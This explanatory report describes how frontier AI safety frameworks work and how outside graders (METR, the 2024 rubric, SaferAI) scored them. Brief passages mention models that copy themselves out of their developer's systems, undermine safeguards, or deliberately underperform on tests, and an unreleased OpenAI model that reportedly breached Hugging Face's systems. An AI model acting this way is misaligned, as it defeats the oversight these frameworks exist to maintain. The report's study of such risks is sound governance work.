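# How Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Scored Against Published Grading Rubrics

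## What safety frameworks are and why outsiders grade them

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and AI systems that escape human control. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a catastrophe as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, a threshold it acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary. There is no common standard for how much risk is acceptable, so each company decides for itself. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but laws in California and the European Union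 now refer to them.

### The if-then rule

Most frameworks are based on a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it goes further.

OpenAI's rule for biological and chemical weapons is a simple example. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give novices, people with only basic training in the field, meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could. This wording appears in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a collection of extracts from the frameworks published by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that has reached a High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently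 minimize" the risks. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model.

In 2026 OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity. On 7 August it determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, monitored every use of the model with tools, and was keeping a significant number of research workloads on hold until they met the new standard. *Path to Astra*, dated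 1 September, confirmed the designation and said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone guiding each step.

OpenAI applied the rule in this case, but the rule wasn't the only factor. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI cited both that incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down. It is hard to say how much OpenAI would have done because of the threshold alone.

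### The four usual parts

Alaga and colleagues divide a typical framework into risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance.

Risk identification means describing how a model could cause a catastrophe. Companies write threat models, which describe plausible ways an ability could lead to harm, and derive their thresholds from them. METR found that the three most common threat models were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Coverage varies a good deal. Meta's framework is limited to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

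In risk assessment, a company gathers evidence about what a model can do. It runs tests, usually called evaluations, and decides beforehand which results would count as crossing a threshold. The tests often compare what people can achieve with the model to what they could achieve without it. A model may have abilities that a weak test fails to bring out, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet legal requirements, treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

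Risk mitigation covers the safeguards for each level of ability. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to run a stolen copy. Others limit what users can do with the model, such as by filtering dangerous requests. Frameworks usually also contain red lines, points at which the company must stop developing or deploying a model until it can make the model safe.

Governance covers who makes these decisions, who checks them, and how the company revises the document. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

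*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), called the SaferAI study after the organisation behind it, uses nearly the same four parts but asks for a stricter if-then rule. A company first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then chooses a key risk indicator, such as a score on a test of dangerous capability, and a key control indicator, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. If the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must also reach a set value, and the company must be able to show why that pairing keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance. If it cannot achieve the required control, it pauses. Because both the trigger and the required response are measurable, outsiders can far more easily tell whether the company has kept its promise.

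### From one framework to twelve

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original included a promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. OpenAI published a "beta" version of its own framework on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. Google DeepMind published its first version in May 2024.

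The same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul. Each promised to produce a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. The commitments turned a practice of three leading developers into something close to an industry norm and gave outsiders a deadline to hold the signatories to.

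The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Six of the original sixteen signatories are missing from the list: IBM, Samsung Electronics, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. METR mentions in a footnote that IBM and Samsung had published "similar documents". The December 2025 edition lists the same twelve companies, which are the ones Stelling and colleagues graded.

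Companies revise their frameworks, some of them often, so a grade applies only to one version at one date. The table lists the versions for the five developers discussed most below.

| Company and framework | Versions | Position at the latest date covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 September 2023); 2.0 (15 October 2024); 2.1 (31 March 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 February 2026); 3.1 (2 April 2026); 3.2 (29 April 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 July 2026) | 3.4 current on 2 December 2026 |
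| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 December 2023); Version 2 (April 2025) | Revision announced on 18 August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (May 2024); 2.0 (February 2025); 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 listed in December 2025 |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | First published February 2025 | Listed in December 2025 |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Draft (20 February 2025); full version (August 2025) | Full version listed in December 2025 |

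The Anthropic dates come from the changelog in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The policy's web page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists 3.4 as the current version. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI go only as far as METR's December 2025 edition, so they would not show any later revisions.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a framework has changed. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was a complete rewrite, whereas Anthropic describes the textual changes in 3.1 as minor clarifications. OpenAI's next change may be large. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework, most of which dated back to 2023, now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it had imagined then. OpenAI itself said only that it would "evolve" the framework.

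Graders of OpenAI must also choose what to read. Its Frontier Governance Framework overlaps with its Preparedness Framework, and the company describes its practices as the sum of the two, but their definitions differ. The Frontier Governance Framework, which is the legal document, covers, among other things, risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That is far below the 10,000 deaths Alaga and colleagues had in mind. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. Someone who grades only a company's better-known framework may miss commitments it has made elsewhere.

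### The case for grading

Alaga and colleagues argue that people outside these companies should grade their policies because keeping the risks of future AI systems at an acceptable level, with high confidence, is extremely hard, and early frameworks were bound to have serious gaps. Graders can point out those gaps while there is still time to close them, much as peer reviewers do with a manuscript.

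Stelling and colleagues also note that aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents. Some harms from AI, however, could be irreversible or global, and AI capabilities may develop before the safeguards do. A company therefore has to plan for dangers that have not appeared yet, and its written plan is one of the few things an outsider can examine in advance.

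Grades may also change how companies behave. Many AI developers want to look responsible, and Alaga and colleagues hope that grades will set off a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have the best framework. They say this depends on the grades being public and people regarding the grading as legitimate. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often do respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Comparing frameworks also helps because once one company has committed to a measure, its rivals will find it harder to argue that the measure is impractical or premature.

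Competition between developers complicates this hope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, and it declines to commit Anthropic alone to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. A good grade rewards a company for strict promises but does nothing to slow its competitors, and the benefit to its reputation may not outweigh the commercial cost when that cost is high.

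The argument from regulation depends less on the companies' goodwill. A regulator could require a specific framework, and officials would then have to check compliance. Or it could require only that companies keep risk acceptably low, and officials would have to judge whether a given framework achieves that. Both tasks require skills that take time to build, so in 2024 Alaga and colleagues wanted the practice to start before the law required it. Frameworks are now part of the law in two jurisdictions, so officials there need those skills now.

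Independent grades also give the public, including journalists and voters, something to compare with a company's own account. Most people cannot judge a technical policy on dangerous capabilities, and a company has an incentive to present its policy favorably. Alaga and colleagues use the term "safety washing" for claims that a framework is better than it is. Stelling and colleagues also include investors, campaign groups, and businesses that build products on these models and might inherit some of the liability in the audience for grades.

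### Listing the contents and judging them

METR's report is the standard description of the frameworks, but it doesn't grade them. It names nine elements that recur across the frameworks, quotes the relevant passages and counts how many of the twelve companies include each one.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
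| Safeguards at deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Process for updating the framework | 12 | 12 |

The counts show what the industry has in common. They also show that the if-then rule is not universal, since METR finds no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Between the two editions, the totals either rose or held steady. The number of companies with a schedule for testing stayed at nine because Meta joined the group and xAI dropped out.

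A count of this kind does not show how strong each commitment is. METR includes xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, though the passage it quotes refers to thresholds and metrics that xAI "may utilize". The nine also include Microsoft, which describes its thresholds as qualitative and prefers them for their flexibility. METR does not try to judge whether wording like this is good enough. The problem is clearer with accountability, which METR credits to all twelve companies because they say they intend to set up internal and external oversight. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the same twelve a score of zero for the involvement of internal auditors.

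To turn the list into a verdict, a grader needs a standard for what a good framework would contain and a scale for measuring how far a framework falls short of it. Like METR, the UK AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described frameworks without grading them. AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have published scores or ratings, and the last of these gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index (the FLI Index). Two 2024 papers, one by Alaga and colleagues and another by Titus, proposed criteria for grading frameworks but did not apply them to any company.

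## The first checklists and the A-to-F rubric of 2024

Outsiders began grading AI companies' safety policies before most companies had a safety framework. In September 2023, the UK Technology Secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies for the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The developers did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guidance document with 42 recommended practices in nine categories. Researchers could now compare the companies' policies with an official list.

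### Six companies and 42 practices

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues made the comparison within days, in a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Fifteen researchers, including the review's authors, scored six companies on every practice. A company received 2 points if it met the practice, 1 if it "maybe" met it and 0 if it did not. At least two people independently assigned or checked each score. A company could earn at most 84 points, and the reviewers converted percentages into letter grades: A from 90%, B from 80%, C from 70%, D from 60%, E from 50%, and F below that.

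| Company | Score | Letter | Main reason for lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Little on how it collects and audits training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Nothing on model cards, no commitment to outside audits |
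| Meta | 48% | F | Weak on protecting model weights and preventing misuse |

A "maybe" earns half marks, so these percentages don't show how many practices a company definitely met. Anthropic's 82% comes to 69 points, which a company could reach by clearly meeting 34 of the practices and possibly meeting one more, or by clearly meeting 27 and possibly meeting the other 15. Anthropic could therefore have definitely met anywhere from 64% to 81% of the practices. Small gaps between companies' scores also mean little. If the scorers used only whole points, a single point out of 84 separated OpenAI from Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

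The scores also depended on how well each company had answered the government's request. Anthropic seems to have taken the practices on input data to be about its users' data, when the government also meant training data. It therefore wrote nothing about auditing its datasets and lost points, however well or badly it actually handled training data. Meta scored low in the categories on preventing misuse partly because it favored releasing model weights openly. The government guidance acknowledged that developers who do this lose many of the usual methods for preventing misuse, such as withdrawing a model after release.

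None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its input data, or the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. All six met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that this was because the government had worded it too broadly.

The review covered far more than what later became safety frameworks. The closest category in the guidance was "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for the if-then rule. Anthropic was the only one of the six with a published policy of this kind, so it did particularly well in that category.

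### A closer reading of Anthropic's policy

*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), by four researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared the contents of Anthropic's original policy with the scaling section of the same government guidance. That section breaks down into 27 more specific recommendations. Each researcher separately chose six that they considered essential, meaning that any scaling policy without them would fail to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. They kept the eight that at least half of them supported and combined two on risk thresholds, leaving seven practices.

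They gave no scores, but they thought Anthropic did well on several practices. It combined tests of what models could do now with forecasts of what they would do later, and it tested models during training every three months and after every fourfold increase in computing power. It promised to plan for a pause. It also set targets for some safeguards, which meant the company had to keep working until a model passed, rather than just complete a list of steps.

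The gaps were in other practices, namely monitoring, government involvement and outside audits. Anthropic appeared to monitor models after release only through automated detection. The policy involved governments only in an extreme emergency, when Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions to respond to a reckless actor. It required outside audits only at ASL-4, the highest of its four AI Safety Levels, which were modeled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted outside verification at ASL-3, where, under the policy, Anthropic already expected a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse.

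Their most detailed criticism concerned the thresholds. A model would reach ASL-3 if it "substantially" increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, and experts could easily disagree about what that meant. Other industries set numerical limits. According to a survey the researchers cite, the maximum risk that regulators and industry bodies accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, roughly Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, ranges from one event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. The level these bodies call "broadly acceptable" is usually a hundred times lower. The researchers tentatively proposed putting the ASL-4 threshold somewhere in the maximum-risk range and the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times below it.

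Anthropic's provisional ASL-4 threshold for misuse was the point at which AI became the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. The researchers took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. By one estimate, the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster that kills more than 1,000 people is above 1% without AI. That is at least a hundred times the most lenient maximum in the survey.

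A relative threshold also moves when nothing about AI has changed. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, the AI risk would also have to reach 10% before the stricter safeguards applied. If the non-AI risk fell far enough, a model could reach ASL-4 without becoming any more dangerous. The researchers therefore preferred an absolute threshold, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have happened without AI.

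The comparison with other industries is somewhat harsh on Anthropic. The ASL thresholds describe a model's risk before safeguards, and crossing one is supposed to trigger more safeguards. A model could cross a 1% threshold and pose a much smaller risk once those safeguards were in place. The criticism still holds, because the policy did not say how small the remaining risk had to be.

The two comparisons used the same government document and assessed Anthropic only a few months apart. In the first, Anthropic was well ahead on responsible scaling, mostly because its competitors had published nothing. In the second, researchers examined individual commitments and found vague thresholds and little outside verification. A ranking can therefore look reassuring even when the top company has serious gaps.

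### Titus's nine criteria

Another early attempt did without the government's list. Titus's nine criteria (2024) appeared in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a response to a request for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They say that a framework should:

1. cover the full breadth of catastrophic risks, including unknown future ones;
2. state how much risk the developer accepts, in terms of likelihood and severity;
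3. define capability levels and risk thresholds clearly, with numbers where possible;
4. describe in detail how the developer will test its models;
5. commit to specific safeguards for each threshold in advance;
6. choose safeguards that are actually effective against catastrophic risks;
7. include governance structures that make sure the developer keeps its commitments;
8. provide for regular updates;
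9. make most test methods and results public for models above the lowest risk level.

Titus checked the first frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI against each of the nine criteria but gave no scores. Neither company had stated the level of risk it would accept, and both had thresholds that reasonable people could interpret differently. Anthropic's tests for autonomous behavior were impressively detailed, but its tests for misuse were much less well defined. Titus considered both frameworks better than nothing and worth encouraging, but too vague and not cautious enough.

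The difference between the fifth and sixth criteria matters most for later grading. OpenAI had committed in advance to safeguards that would bring a model at the "critical" level of autonomy back down to "high" risk before development continued. But "critical" was defined partly by a model's ability to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems under the security then in place, and Titus points out that such a model could get around the other safeguards as well. OpenAI did reasonably well on the fifth criterion because its commitment was specific, but the commitment might not have worked. A more cautious rule would have prevented OpenAI from training a model that came close to the threshold.

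Titus thought the sixth criterion was perhaps the most important and the hardest to assess, since no one had studied empirically whether such safeguards prevent catastrophes. The list is also somewhat circular because Titus adapted it from METR's proposal for scaling policies and from the frameworks under review. It was therefore more likely to show where a company fell short of an existing idea than to reveal something everyone had missed.

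### Three categories, seven criteria and 21 indicators

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung published their rubric in September 2024. They started from what a framework has to achieve, whereas the government's guidance listed practices. The rubric has three categories: effectiveness (whether the framework can keep risk acceptably low), adherence (whether the company follows it) and assurance (whether outsiders have grounds for believing both). These categories contain seven criteria, and 21 narrower indicators help a grader judge each criterion.

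| Category | Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it would still work if circumstances changed or assumptions failed | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
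| Adherence | Feasibility | Whether the company is able to do what it promises | Difficulty of the commitments; the developer's competence; resources committed |
| Adherence | Compliance | Whether the company's people are likely to do it | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether those who carry it out have the means and the authority | Access to resources; autonomy |
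| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the framework and the reasons for it | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether independent people examine the framework and its implementation | Expert vetting; compliance audits |

To judge credibility, a grader looks for a plausible causal link between each commitment and lower risk, and then for evidence and expert opinion to support it. Robustness means allowing for the possibility that the company has made a mistake. A safety margin means acting before a model reaches the dangerous level, in case the tests underestimate the model. Redundancy means having a second safeguard in case the first fails.

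Compliance covers the company's internal arrangements. Someone should be responsible for each commitment, staff should have reasons to keep it, and others in the company should notice if they don't. Empowerment is graded separately because a conscientious safety team may still lack staff, computing power or the independence to give management an unwelcome answer.

A framework can deserve a high grade for credibility and a low one for compliance. For example, a company might promise that once a model can help novices make a biological weapon, it will keep the model's weights under security strong enough to stop a government's hackers, and will release nothing until outside biologists agree that its filters work. Experts might consider this plan sound, but the company might have nobody responsible for running the tests, tie managers' bonuses to launch dates, and never check whether teams follow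 the plan.

The second company promises only to run a short multiple-choice biology quiz before each release. A named executive is in charge of the quiz, auditors inspect the records, and the board sees the results. The company will almost certainly keep its promise, but doing so will do little to prevent a catastrophe. Its grades are the reverse of the first company's. A checklist that awards a point for each commitment and each internal control could easily give both companies the same total.

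Feasibility can also conflict with credibility. Anthropic's first policy required an "affirmative case" at ASL-4, an argument with evidence that its models would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe. Anderson-Samways and colleagues praised the requirement, although they thought a foolproof case might be close to impossible without better methods of testing. Under the rubric, the requirement would raise the credibility grade and lower the feasibility grade. This is useful to know because a company that cannot meet its own requirement will have to either rewrite it or stop.

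Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may not be exhaustive. The rubric has no separate criterion for the breadth of risks a framework covers, the first item on Titus's list, so a grader would have to consider it under credibility. The grader might then give a high mark to a company with an excellent plan for biological weapons but no plan for models that escape human control.

### Six grades and three ways to assign them

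Each of the seven criteria gets its own grade, from A for the gold standard to F for substandard. The 2023 review used the same six letters but calculated them from points. In the 2024 rubric, graders consider the indicators and then judge the grade directly. This lets them account for commitments that are formally present but practically useless. Alaga and colleagues recognize that it also creates problems, because qualities such as robustness are hard to measure objectively and adjacent grades can be hard to tell apart. Two careful readers could interpret a framework the same way and still disagree about whether it deserves a C or a D.

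The paper includes a table of grades for hypothetical frameworks. The table shows what a finished comparison would look like and contains no grades for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any other company.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways of producing real grades. The simplest is a survey, in which several experts read the framework and fill in the rubric. Averaging their answers reduces the influence of any one person, and the spread of the answers shows roughly how subjective a grade is. In a Delphi study, the experts first grade on their own, then learn how the others graded and why, and then grade again. If they still disagree, it probably isn't just because someone overlooked a passage.

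In an audit, fewer reviewers study a company in more depth, with access to internal documents and staff. Some of the criteria suit only this method. Transparency is fairly easy to judge from a public text, but empowerment is harder. Readers can learn whether a company has named someone to oversee compliance, but not whether that person has ever managed to delay a release. Surveying many experts who have read only the public document would make the assessment of empowerment more stable, but not necessarily more accurate.

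All three methods also require graders who know a lot about AI safety, which the paper lists as one of the rubric's limitations. To judge whether a safeguard would stop a determined attacker, a grader must understand both the safeguard and the attack. Many people with that knowledge work or have worked for AI companies, which makes it harder to assemble a panel that is both expert and independent.

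No published survey, Delphi study or audit appears to have applied the rubric to a real framework since. The nearest thing to a Delphi study of company policies is still the 2023 review, which came out almost a year before the rubric and borrowed from methods of structured expert judgment, with independent scoring and opportunities for discussion. The audit is the most developed of the three ideas. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) develops a plan for independent reviewers to check whether a company follows its own framework, and leaves the question of whether the framework is adequate to separate reviews.

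Later graders also used letter grades but applied different criteria. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments on whether they had done what they promised. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies received an F. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has a section on safety frameworks with its own indicators. Grades from these two groups are not comparable with each other or with grades on the 2024 rubric.

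### Whether to average or multiply

A completed rubric consists of seven letter grades. Alaga and colleagues advise against combining them into a single overall grade, although readers will want to know which company came first. In a footnote, they raise the possibility of multiplying the scores instead of averaging them.

Suppose a framework scores 0.8 for effectiveness, 0.8 for adherence and 0.1 for assurance, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The average is about 0.57, which looks mediocre but tolerable, while the product is 0.064, which looks like failure.

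The category scores are multiplied because the categories depend on one another. A plan that would eliminate nearly all the risk provides no protection if the company ignores it, and following a useless plan perfectly provides none either. An average would let a high score in one category make up for a low score in another, whereas a product is zero if any category scores zero.

The choice between averaging and multiplying can change which framework ranks higher. A second framework that scores 0.5 in all three categories has an average of 0.50, which is lower than the first framework's, but its product is 0.125, almost twice the first one's. A company could raise its average by concentrating on the categories where points were easiest to earn, but to raise its product it would do better to improve its weakest category.

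Multiplying scores also has a drawback, because it makes every framework look bad. Three scores of 0.8 multiply to 0.512. Taking the cube root returns the result to the original scale, so three scores of 0.8 give 0.8, and the framework with the 0.1 gets 0.4, still well below its average of 0.57.

Multiplication also suits effectiveness and adherence better than it suits assurance, because the protection people get depends on a plan being both effective and followed. A company could strictly follow an excellent plan while telling outsiders almost nothing. The public would be just as safe as if the company had been open, but outsiders would have no good reason to believe it. A product of 0.064 is a fair summary of how much confidence they should have in the framework, but it could greatly underestimate how well the framework works. The product would be the same if the 0.1 were for adherence,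 which would mean the company mostly ignored its own rules.

A total score also requires a weight for each criterion, which the rubric does not provide. The letters rank frameworks but don't measure the distance between grades. Converting them to evenly spaced numbers assumes that going from F to E is worth as much as going from B to A, but a framework that is poor instead of substandard might already prevent much more harm. These are good reasons to publish the seven grades separately, so that readers can see where a framework is weak and decide how much that matters.

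Alaga and colleagues concede that their rubric's seven separate grades do not necessarily tell a company what to change. Stelling and colleagues make the same criticism of both 2024 proposals, because a word like "robustness" names a good property without specifying which practices would achieve it. They use 65 narrower criteria and suggest an improvement for every company on each one. They expect a framework that scores well on these criteria to also do well on the broader rubrics, but nobody has yet tested this by grading the same frameworks both ways.

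## Overall scores, and what frameworks did well and badly

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The four dimensions in the table count equally toward the overall score, though the 65 criteria within them have different weights. On the grading scale, 10% means that a company barely acknowledges a practice, 25% that it partially addresses it, 50% that it covers it moderately but leaves important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. The median framework therefore falls between barely acknowledging good practice and partially addressing it.

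| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
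| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The graders scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's and the full version of xAI's, all from 2025. For the other eight companies, they scored the frameworks published to meet the Seoul commitments. Anthropic also issued a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but the graders used version 2.2 because it was more comprehensive.

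Some of these documents are out of date, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found that updated frameworks had "weak teeth". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments.

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third. SaferAI discloses that it contributed to writing G42's framework, so it was partly grading its own advice.

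Companies with similar totals can have different strengths. xAI and Nvidia both scored 16%, but xAI did better at describing risks and much worse at describing safeguards. The order at the top also depends on averaging the four dimension scores. Multiplying them and taking the fourth root, in line with an alternative that Alaga and colleagues raised, gives OpenAI about 33.0% and Anthropic 32.4%. OpenAI moves ahead because its scores are more even.

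Cohere's last place, at 8%, partly reflects a disagreement about what a framework is for. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasize risks in particular areas of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere concentrates on risks it considers observable today, such as insecure or discriminatory outputs, and argues that research on catastrophic capabilities lacks mature methods and clear threat models. Stelling and colleagues respond that the possible harms from catastrophic risks are so large that a company needs very strong reasons to leave them out, and they don't think Cohere provides any. Cohere did have the highest score of any company, 75%, for ranking risks by likelihood and severity.

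### Where the frameworks earned marks

More than half of the companies scored at least 50% on only four of the 65 criteria. Ten companies reached that score for their go/no-go procedures, nine for telling the public what risks their models pose, seven for describing their governance structure, and seven for setting security goals to match their capability thresholds.

The go/no-go criterion covers how a company decides whether to develop or deploy a model, and on what basis. Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 75%. At Amazon, the team that tests a model reports any result above a capability threshold to the senior vice president for that model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the planned safeguards and the results of testing them before approving a release. At Anthropic, the capability report went to the chief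 executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. xAI and Cohere scored 10% because their procedures were vague.

Companies earn these marks for making clear who decides, so a company can get 75% even if its decision-makers are free to accept a great deal of risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, explicitly makes its leadership responsible for accepting whatever risk remains after safeguards.

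Reaching 50% for public reporting was easier still. Amazon did so by listing its three risk areas and promising to publish information about its safety tests when it launches a frontier model.

The security goals are more substantial. G42 scored 90%, the highest mark, for describing what each level of security should achieve. At its second level, it must be highly unlikely that a malicious person or organization, even a state-sponsored one, could obtain the model's weights. Google DeepMind scored 75% for linking its thresholds for misuse and AI research to security levels devised by RAND, a research organization, and explaining each choice. It chose RAND's second level for models that help with biological or chemical weapons, reasoning that the people who would gain most from such a model have limited resources and probably couldn't steal one with that much protection. OpenAI scored only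 10% because it didn't say how much security would be enough.

Most companies also name the main kinds of catastrophic risk. Nine of the twelve monitor two to four broad areas, usually drawn from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 75% for coverage. Google DeepMind was the only company to include all four areas, and OpenAI divided loss of control into more specific problems, including models that copy themselves, undermine safeguards or deliberately do badly on tests. Only five companies reached 50%, because the graders also wanted good reasons for leaving a risk out. Anthropic excluded persuasion, saying the capability was not yet well enough understood, but the graders thought this was a reason to study it more closely.

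Meta and xAI went furthest in explaining how a harm might occur. Meta describes an attack in which a model, without human help, breaks into a fully updated corporate network and steals data or demands a ransom. It also names an ability that would make this possible, such as reliably solving hacking challenges at a professional level. xAI breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon into concrete steps, which lets it consider where a safeguard could interrupt the process. Meta scored 41% for this kind of risk modeling and xAI scored 31%, while no other company scored above 29%.

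Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest, at 50%, for defining capability thresholds in words. All three have more than one level, so a model can trigger some safeguards before it reaches the most dangerous one. Amazon and Google DeepMind scored 25%, partly because they generally have a single threshold for each risk.

OpenAI also has a threshold that is close to measurable, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if OpenAI can make an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. Most thresholds are much less definite. Amazon's refer to "material uplift", meaning a substantial increase in what an attacker can do. Amazon points out that controlled trials can measure this, but doesn't say how large a difference would count as material.

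The frameworks' most detailed passages are about computer security. Amazon scored 74% for its security measures, the highest of any company, with Microsoft next at 49%. Amazon's description takes up nearly three pages and specifies the encryption it uses for model data and the physical security keys staff need to log in. Its engineers also write mathematical proofs that critical software, such as the code that controls access, behaves as intended, and Amazon's systems reject any code change that breaks a proof. Naver, which described no security measures, and xAI, which said only that its standards were appropriate, both scored 0%.

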